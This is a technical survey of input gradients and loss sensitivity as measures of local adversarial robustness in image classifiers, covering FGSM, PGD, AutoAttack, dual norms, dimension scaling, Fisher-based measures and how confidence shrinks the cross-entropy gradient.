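# Loss Sensitivity and Input Gradients as Measures of Local Robustness, and Their Relation to Prediction Confidence

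## Classifiers, losses and small input perturbations

The input gradient of a classifier is the derivative of its loss at one example with respect to the input, with the model's weights held fixed. For an image, each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Researchers use the gradient's overall size as a measure of local robustness, meaning how well a prediction withstands small changes to the input. Loss sensitivity is how much the loss at an example changes under a small input perturbation, which the input gradient determines to first order. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas a thorough search for a harmful perturbation can take thousands of passes.

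Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of it from two datasets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Less of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs.

### Logits, confidence and margin

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

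$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$, so $L = -\log p_y$. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative, and an input with a margin of zero is on the decision boundary.

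Suppose that a model with three classes produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for some photograph. The loss and the margin then depend on which label is the true one:

| Class | Logit | Softmax probability | Loss if this class is correct | Margin if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.844 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.114 | 2.17 | −2 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.042 | 3.17 | −3 |

The model predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.844 in every row, because confidence takes no account of the label.

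Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and a small change to its pixels moves the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1. The model now predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.515. The loss has risen from 0.17 to 0.86, and the margin has fallen from 2 to −0.2. Only the margin shows the error directly, because it is negative whenever the prediction is wrong. The correct class now has a probability of 0.42, and if the remaining 0.58 were split evenly between dog and fox, the prediction would be right at the same loss. With three classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above 1.10 guarantees a wrong one, but between those values the prediction can be either. For this reason, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the margin instead of the cross-entropy to see where decisions change.

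### Adversarial examples and the safe radius

An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies even though it is close to a correctly classified one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of "close" for images: the distance from the original must not exceed a limit $\epsilon$, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The limit and the distance measure together make up the threat model.

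Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two distances. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel, but each only slightly. The $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a common $\ell_\infty$ limit for it is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that amount covers an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. An $\ell_2$ limit of 1.74 would also permit changing one value from 0 to 1, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. The same number therefore sets a different limit in each norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) scales an $\ell_2$ limit with the square root of the number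 of input values to keep the typical change per pixel constant. Both norms only roughly approximate whether a person would regard two images as the same picture.

The safe radius of an input is the distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) framed the search for such a point as an optimisation problem in which the aim is to find the smallest perturbation, in the $\ell_2$ norm, that makes the model output a chosen other class while keeping the pixels in range. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network. The distance to any adversarial example that an attack finds is an upper bound on the safe radius, but a failed attack gives no lower bound because a better one might have succeeded.

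The safe radius is defined for the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct, so a misclassified image can have a large safe radius. Definitions of vulnerability differ on whether correctness matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues count every change of class within the perturbation limit, including from one wrong class to another. Robust accuracy, the more common measure, is the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size.

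### Attacks as measuring instruments

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack in wide use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, obtained it by treating the loss as a linear function of the input. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the best move on a linear function is to shift every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

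$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst perturbation. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised a logistic regression model's error from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling MNIST 3s from 7s. For a deep network, it only approximates the worst perturbation, but it is often still damaging. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits at the same $\epsilon$, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

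Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at the original image or at a random point within the perturbation limit and repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the gradient. After each step, it moves the result back within the limit if necessary and computes a new gradient there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses.

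Later tests showed that PGD as people commonly run it can fall well short. Croce and Hein traced failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it for a particular model:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- APGD on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
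- FAB, an existing attack that also uses gradients, again with nine target classes
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, and a weak attack inflates it. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

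At each step, adversarial training perturbs the training inputs to raise the loss under the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the perturbation. Versions that use FGSM need less computation, but can fail because they take only a single step.

### Two loss surfaces

The phrase "loss landscape" refers to two objects. The input loss surface is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights fixed. The weight loss surface is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed. Most studies of "flat minima" describe the weight loss surface. The input gradient is the slope of the input loss surface.

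Yu and colleagues showed that two networks can have similar loss surfaces over their weights but very different ones over their input. They compared two ResNets of the same design on CIFAR-10, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. Both classified about 90% of clean images correctly, but under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, their accuracies were 0.0% and 44.71% respectively. Plotted against the weights, both losses lay in wide, flat basins with no obvious difference between them. Plotted against the input, the ordinary network's loss formed a narrow, steep pit around the image, while the adversarially trained network's loss stayed low over a wide area. These plots show only two-dimensional slices of very high-dimensional spaces, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure it.

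*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) also relates robustness to the weight loss surface. It describes an adversarially trained network that resisted attack on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. Across several training methods, this gap was smaller when the weight loss surface was flatter. The surface was computed from the adversarial loss, using new adversarial examples for each shifted set of weights. Earlier attempts had reused a fixed set of examples and found no clear link. A flatter surface did not always mean higher robustness, however. The method with the flattest surface, which stopped training early, did not have the highest robust accuracy on test images, because its robustness on the training images was also low.

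The two surfaces also respond differently to rescaling the weights. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The input loss surface therefore stays the same, while the weight loss surface becomes flatter along the first layer's weights and steeper along the second's. Because of this, any claim that a weight surface is flat must specify a scale, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measures weight changes relative to the size of each layer's weights. Input gradients do not need this correction, although they do depend on the scale of the pixels and of the logits.

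### Early uses of the input gradient

Researchers used input derivatives in training long before adversarial examples were discovered. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) added a term based on input derivatives to the usual training loss, so that small changes to a character would change the output less. Their aim was better accuracy on unseen characters. They named the method double backpropagation because training on a loss that already contains a derivative requires another round of differentiation. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) revived the method as a defence against attacks, and *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) traces it through later work on generative models and inverse problems.

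Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", searched for perturbations with the gradient-based optimiser L-BFGS. They minimised the loss for a chosen wrong class, plus a penalty that kept the perturbation small, and succeeded on every sample they tried. Random noise was much less damaging. A network still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Higher clean accuracy did not mean that more distortion was needed to fool a classifier. A network with 1.64% test error required an average distortion of 0.058, while a heavily regularised linear classifier with 20% test error required 0.14.

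The same paper also gives an upper bound on a network's sensitivity, calculated from its weights. The bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. A small product would rule out adversarial examples within some distance, but a large product does not prove that any exist. For the eight layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the published factors multiply to about 790,000, so the bound is far too loose to certify anything useful.

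Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient evaluation (FGSM). They took its success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier accounts had blamed extreme nonlinearity. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of inputs even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$. Training on FGSM examples cut the maxout network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

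The term "loss-sensitivity" comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017), which examined how strongly individual training examples influence a network. Arpit and colleagues took the average loss after $t$ training updates, differentiated it with respect to the pixels of an example from earlier in training, summed the absolute values and averaged the result over training. Changing those pixels alters the update that the example produces, and therefore the later weights and loss. Their gradient includes this effect on the weights, whereas the input gradient in robustness research holds the weights fixed. In a small network trained on 1,000 reduced MNIST digits, only a few real examples had high values, but with random data nearly all of them did. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the network memorises noise in a way it does not memorise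 real digits.

A low value of Arpit and colleagues' measure does not imply that a prediction will stay the same when the input is perturbed. To study whether the predicted class changes near an example, they used a separate procedure to search a small box around it. They added random noise to the search steps because FGSM can stall where the gradient is zero, even if the prediction changes sharply a short distance away.

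## The gradient norm as an estimate of the change in loss

The input gradient contains one number per input value, but a robustness measure should be a single number. The usual choice is the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ could cause. To first order, this rise equals $\epsilon$ times a norm of the input gradient, and the right norm depends on how we measure the perturbation's size.

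### From the Taylor expansion to the dual norm

Let $g$ be the input gradient at an image $x$ with $d$ input values, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation. The first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss near $x$ with a linear function:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The estimate becomes exact as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. For larger perturbations, its error depends on how quickly the gradient changes. The estimated change is a sum with one term per input value, so the worst perturbation makes this sum as large as the limit on the perturbation's size allows.

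Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, whatever the other entries are. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, which makes the term equal to $\epsilon|g_i|$. Adding up the terms gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

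The maximiser is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, the FGSM perturbation. The $\ell_1$ norm appears because an $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each coordinate separately, so every gradient entry contributes in proportion to its absolute value.

An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches this value when $\delta$ points in the direction of $g$. The worst-case rise is therefore $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes, the best choice is to spend everything on the pixel with the steepest slope. The table shows all three cases for a model with three inputs, a gradient of (0.3, −0.4, 0) and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

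| Limit on the perturbation | Worst perturbation | Norm of the gradient | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | $\ell_1$: 0.7 | 0.07 |
| $\ell_2$ | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | $\ell_2$: 0.5 | 0.05 |
| $\ell_1$ | (0, −0.1, 0) | $\ell_\infty$: 0.4 | 0.04 |

The general rule uses the dual norm, which is the largest value of $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ when $\delta$ has a norm of at most 1. The dual of the $\ell_p$ norm is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that, to first order, an attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the input gradient.

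The formula doesn't require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are at 0 and cannot go lower, so for such images the formula overstates even the linear estimate of the change in loss. The gradient norm also depends on the units of the input. On a 0–255 scale, the gradient is 255 times smaller than on a 0–1 scale and $\epsilon$ is 255 times larger, so only their product is comparable between papers.

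### Worst-case and random perturbations

If a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and every coordinate of its gradient has a size of 0.01, the $\ell_1$ norm is 30.72. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the estimated worst-case rise in loss is about 0.96, even though each input value contributes only about 0.0003. If the image were the cat from the three-class example, this rise would take the loss from 0.17 to 1.13, which is above the 1.10 threshold where an error is certain.

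If each value still moves by 8/255, but in a direction chosen independently at random, each term is equally likely to be plus or minus 0.00031, so the average change is zero. The variances of the 3,072 terms add, giving a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.00031$, or about 0.017. The worst case is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times larger, although the two perturbations change every value by the same amount and differ only in their signs.

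For random signs, the standard deviation is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, so the ratio of the worst case to the random case is $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$. This ratio reaches $\sqrt{d}$ only if all the gradient entries have the same magnitude. If only 1% of the entries were nonzero, all with equal magnitude, the ratio for a CIFAR-10 image would be about 5.5. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the linear estimate of the change in loss for a step of length $\epsilon$ in a uniformly random direction has a standard deviation of $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller than the worst case whatever the shape of the gradient.

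This cancellation explains why training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with noise of the same maximum size as their attack. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with noise that randomly added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at each pixel, and 90.4% with noise drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

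The same factor appears in the distance to the decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. This is because a linear classifier's boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly parallel to the boundary, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each step leads towards it.

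Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. They also examined an intermediate case, in which an attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The distance to the boundary within that subspace is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the safe radius. An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times the safe radius. A perturbation of that size can still be hard to see on an ImageNet photograph, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400.

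Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 random images for each. They compared the smallest perturbation they could find in random subspaces containing between 1% and all of the dimensions to the smallest one overall. The average ratio was within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$ in every case and within 4% for the two ImageNet networks. The ratio for individual images varied more, particularly on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight. They also changed an ImageNet network's prediction to "pineapple" using only perturbations built from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

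A test with random noise is therefore a poor measure of worst-case robustness. A classifier with a nearly flat boundary can tolerate random noise hundreds of times larger than an image's safe radius.

### Growth with input dimension

If the worst case adds up contributions from every pixel, larger images might be easier to attack. Whether they are depends on how the typical size of a gradient entry, $|g|$, changes with $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first work this out for a single neuron connected to every input value, treating its output as the loss. The argument has four steps:

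1. To compare images of different sizes fairly, hold the typical change per pixel constant at $\epsilon_\infty$. The limit in the $\ell_p$ norm is then $\epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$.
2. If all gradient entries have a similar size $|g|$, the dual norm of the gradient is about $d^{1/q}|g|$.
3. The estimated worst-case rise is the product of the two. Since $1/p + 1/q = 1$, it equals $\epsilon_\infty d\,|g|$ for every choice of $p$. To keep it constant as images grow, $|g|$ would have to shrink in proportion to $1/d$.
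4. Standard initialisation gives the weights a variance proportional to $1/d$, so that the neuron's output stays on the same scale however many inputs it has. The gradient of a linear neuron is its weight vector, so $|g|$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The worst-case rise is therefore proportional to $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$.

Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they did not account for typical weights shrinking as the number of inputs grows. The effect is still large after this correction. Suppose the weights are Gaussian with a variance of $1/d$ and the inputs have a mean square of 1, so the neuron's output has a standard deviation of 1. Changing each input by 0.01 in the worst direction then shifts the output by about 0.44 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 3.1 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

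Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then proved the same scaling for deep networks. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over the paths through the network from that pixel to the logit, and each active path contributes the product of its weights. A wider layer creates more paths, but standard initialisation gives each of its outgoing connections a smaller weight. These two effects cancel exactly in the expected square of the derivative, leaving only a factor of $1/d$ from the input layer. The $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient is therefore independent of image size, while its $\ell_1$ norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the network's depth and layer widths.

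The proof relies on several assumptions about the network:

- Each hidden unit has a ReLU that is inactive half of the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and each path crosses a layer at most once.
- The weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, the scheme known as He initialisation.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights attached to the same unit are uncorrelated.
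- For the $\ell_1$ result, every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the edges of the image.

Training breaks the theorem's assumptions about the weights, so whether its prediction holds for trained networks has to be tested. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections have fixed weights. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, also uses fixed weights, and these are smaller than the theorem assumes. A separate theorem predicts that average pooling reduces the gradient. To test this prediction, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three ways of shrinking the image between layers, using 20 networks for each. The networks with average pooling were the most robust, but less so than predicted, and their gradients were about ten times larger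 after training than at initialisation.

Even if the gradient is large at initialisation, a small step might not change the decision, because the gradient might shrink along the way. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, addressed this problem for random convolutional networks whose yes-or-no answer is the sign of a single output. In outline, they first show that the output is probably at most some constant $a$ in size and that its gradient has an $\ell_2$ norm of at least some constant $C$. They then show that the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$, so the slope is at least $2C/3$ throughout that region. Following the gradient for the whole distance therefore changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$ and so enough to flip the sign.

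The constants $a$ and $C$ do not depend on the size of the image, whereas the norm of a typical image grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The necessary perturbation is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the image's norm, which matches Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' scaling. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single gradient step of this size flips the sign with at least 95% probability. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it limits how much wider each layer can be than the previous one. Like the earlier theorem, it applies to untrained networks with random weights.

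### Tests on resized images

To test whether the scaling holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, with the same number of parameters and with filters spread out to cover the same part of the picture, and varied the strength of adversarial training with PGD. Over the last 20 epochs, they measured gradient norms and vulnerability to a PGD attack limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, both on test images.

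Without strong adversarial training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks. Vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength that removed it.

Copying pixels adds no information, so the larger images did not make the task harder. A network could avoid the extra vulnerability by averaging each block of copies back into one pixel. At 256 pixels per side, a block contains 64 copies, and averaging would give each copy 1/64 of the original pixel's gradient, leaving the $\ell_1$ norm unchanged. Networks with ordinary training did not learn to do this. With adversarial training, networks reached about the same balance of accuracy and vulnerability at every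 image size, as though they first reduced the images to their original resolution.

The result also depended on which images were used. On test images, the gradient norms rose during training and grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. On training images, they fell during training and became independent of image size, even without adversarial training, so averaging the gradient norm over training images would have hidden the effect of dimension.

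Enlarged CIFAR-10 images are artificial, but photographs show a similar pattern. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment by shrinking about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes, and found essentially the same dependence on dimension. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on images of vegetable seeds and dishes of food, and on AI-generated images, all reduced to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks, including ResNets and other designs not covered by the earlier theorem, and used some form of defence on three quarters of them. Attacks generally needed smaller changes per pixel as resolution increased.

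The growth was not always as fast as $\sqrt{d}$. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by 6.25, so growth proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ would reduce the necessary change per pixel by the same factor. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool the network on 90% of images fell from 0.000242 to 0.0000432, so the typical change per pixel fell by a factor of only about 2.4. The CIFAR-10 experiment would suggest a weaker dependence like this for an adversarially trained network.

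Researchers disagree about whether the classifier or the data causes the dimension effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to the classifier, since their argument makes no assumptions about the images. Another explanation attributes it to high-dimensional geometry. If the images of each class spread fairly evenly through the input space, almost every image must lie close to a boundary, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real images do not meet this condition, because the estimated volume of each class shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. At such small volumes, the geometric theorems no longer guarantee that adversarial examples exist. This weakens the geometric explanation but does not prove that the classifier is the cause, and they leave the question open.

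### Computing the gradient norm

Backpropagation computes the input gradient the same way it computes the weight gradients, but continues back to the pixels. Differentiating the sum of the losses over a batch gives the gradient for every image at once, provided that no image affects another's output. Batch normalisation breaks this condition in training mode because it rescales each image using statistics from the whole batch, so the network should be in evaluation mode.

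To describe a whole model, researchers usually average the gradient norm over many test images. They must compute each image's norm before averaging, because gradients from different images point in different directions and would partly cancel. The average can hide large differences between images. A mean norm of 30 could come from a model with a norm of 30 at every image, or from one with a norm of 300 at one image in ten and almost zero at the rest.

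The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms can rank models differently, because one model may spread its gradient over many pixels while another concentrates it on a few. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, however, the average $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms were almost exactly proportional, regardless of training method. The ratio between the two norms changed with image size, so a ratio measured at one resolution does not apply at another. In the same networks, the average norm was closely related to measured vulnerability.

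### Related measures without the true label

The loss depends on the correct class, so the gradient norm requires a label. For an unlabelled image, one can use the predicted class instead, but the result then differs from the true value whenever the prediction is wrong. Three related measures avoid the problem by describing how the model's outputs change:

| Measure | Describes | Needs the true label | Backward passes per image, with $K$ classes |
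|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Change in the loss | Yes | 1 |
| Jacobian norm | Change in all outputs | No | $K$, or 1 per random vector |
| Largest Fisher eigenvalue | Change in the predicted probabilities | No | $K$ |
| Largest divergence within a ball | Change in the predictions at a distance | No | 1 per search step |

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, with one row per class. The outputs can be the logits or the probabilities. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm measures an average response. If independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every input value, the expected squared change in the outputs is, to first order, $\sigma^2$ times the squared Frobenius norm.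 Researchers can therefore use random vectors to estimate the norm without computing the full matrix.

The Jacobian norm of the logits includes changes in the logits that the loss gradient leaves out. The loss gradient is a weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows, with weights that depend on the label and the predicted probabilities. A class with almost no probability barely affects the loss gradient unless it is the correct one, but its logit counts fully in the Jacobian norm. The norm can therefore include sensitivity that does not yet appear in the loss, although some of that sensitivity is harmless. For example, a perturbation that adds 1 to every logit contributes to the norm but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

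The input Fisher information matrix removes this harmless part. It describes how quickly the predicted probabilities change around an input:

$$F(x) = \sum_{k} p_k\, u_k u_k^{\top}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the input gradient of the loss if class $k$ were correct, and its weight $p_k$ is the model's probability for that class. The model's predictions therefore replace the label. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, $\lambda_{\max}$, as a robustness measure. The justification uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the divergence between the original and new predictions is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F(x)\,\delta$. If the $\ell_2$ norm of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$,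 the largest possible divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$.

In a model with two classes, let $h$ be the input gradient of the difference between the two logits, and suppose the model predicts one class with probability 0.99. The $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient is $0.01\|h\|_2$ if the prediction is correct and $0.99\|h\|_2$ if it is wrong. The largest Fisher eigenvalue, which measures how easily the prediction changes, is $0.0099\|h\|_2^2$ in both cases because it does not depend on the label. It still depends on confidence through the predicted probabilities.

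For a photograph with 150,000 input values, the Fisher matrix would have more than 20 billion entries, but its largest eigenvalue can be found without building it. A much smaller matrix, with one row and one column per class, has the same largest eigenvalue and can be constructed from the $K$ gradients. Zhang and colleagues summarise a dataset by averaging either the eigenvalues or their reciprocals, and the two averages can lead to different conclusions. A model with eigenvalues of 0.01 and 1 on two images has almost the same mean eigenvalue as one with 0.5 on both, but its mean reciprocal is about 25 times higher, which makes it look far more robust.

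The Jacobian norm, the Fisher eigenvalue and the gradient norm all describe the model at the input itself. Yu, Qin and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, instead look for the perturbation within a limit that changes the predictions most. Their robustness score is the reciprocal of the largest KL divergence that gradient ascent finds:

$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{\delta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x),\,P(x+\delta)\big)}.$$

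If $P$ were the softmax output, this divergence would approach $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$ for a very small $\ell_2$ limit. For larger limits, it also responds to sudden changes some distance from the input, which none of the other measures can detect. However, it requires a search that may fail, as an attack may, and a failed search makes the model look more robust than it is. The search also has to start slightly away from the input, because the divergence's gradient is zero at the input itself.

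For $P$, Yu, Qin and colleagues replace the softmax with a conversion that keeps the score the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. They divide the logits by the largest absolute value among them, add 1, and scale the results to sum to one. The logits 4, 2 and 1 become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and so do the logits 40, 20 and 10, whereas the softmax would raise the first class from 0.844 to almost 1. Adding a constant to every logit changes the result of this conversion but not that of the softmax. The logits 14, 12 and 11 become 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, even though the model's confidence and margin are the same as for 4, 2 and 1.

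## How confidence changes the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary

The loss gradient at an image can be small because the logits barely respond to the input, or because the model is already confident in the correct class. The softmax contributes a factor that depends on confidence and can shrink the gradient by many orders of magnitude. The decision boundary depends only on the logits, so two classifiers that make the same decision on every input can have very different gradient norms.

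### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is the probability $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct class. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The chain rule then gives the input gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

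Each class contributes the gradient of its logit, weighted by the difference between its probability and its label. For the image with logits 4, 2 and 1, the weights depend on which class is correct:

| Correct class | Weight on cat | Weight on dog | Weight on fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Dog | 0.844 | −0.886 | 0.042 |
| Fox | 0.844 | 0.114 | −0.958 |

The weights in each row sum to zero, so we can rewrite the gradient using differences between logits:

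$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_y - z_k).$$

The probabilities in this sum add up to $1 - p_y$, so the norm of the loss gradient is at most $1 - p_y$ times the largest gradient norm among the logit differences. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the norm of the loss gradient is at most a thousandth of that largest norm.

### Correct and wrong predictions with two classes

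With two classes, the only logit difference is the margin $m$, and the probability of the correct class is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, the sigmoid function. The gradient reduces to

$$\nabla_x L = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_x m .$$

The minus sign reflects the fact that the loss rises as the margin falls. If the margin's gradient has norm $G$, the loss gradient has norm $\sigma(-m)\,G$:

| Margin | Prediction | Confidence | Loss | Loss-gradient norm |
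|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Correct | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002$G$ |
| 2 | Correct | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119$G$ |
| 0 | On the boundary | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5$G$ |
| −2 | Wrong | 0.881 | 2.127 | 0.881$G$ |
| −6 | Wrong | 0.998 | 6.002 | 0.998$G$ |

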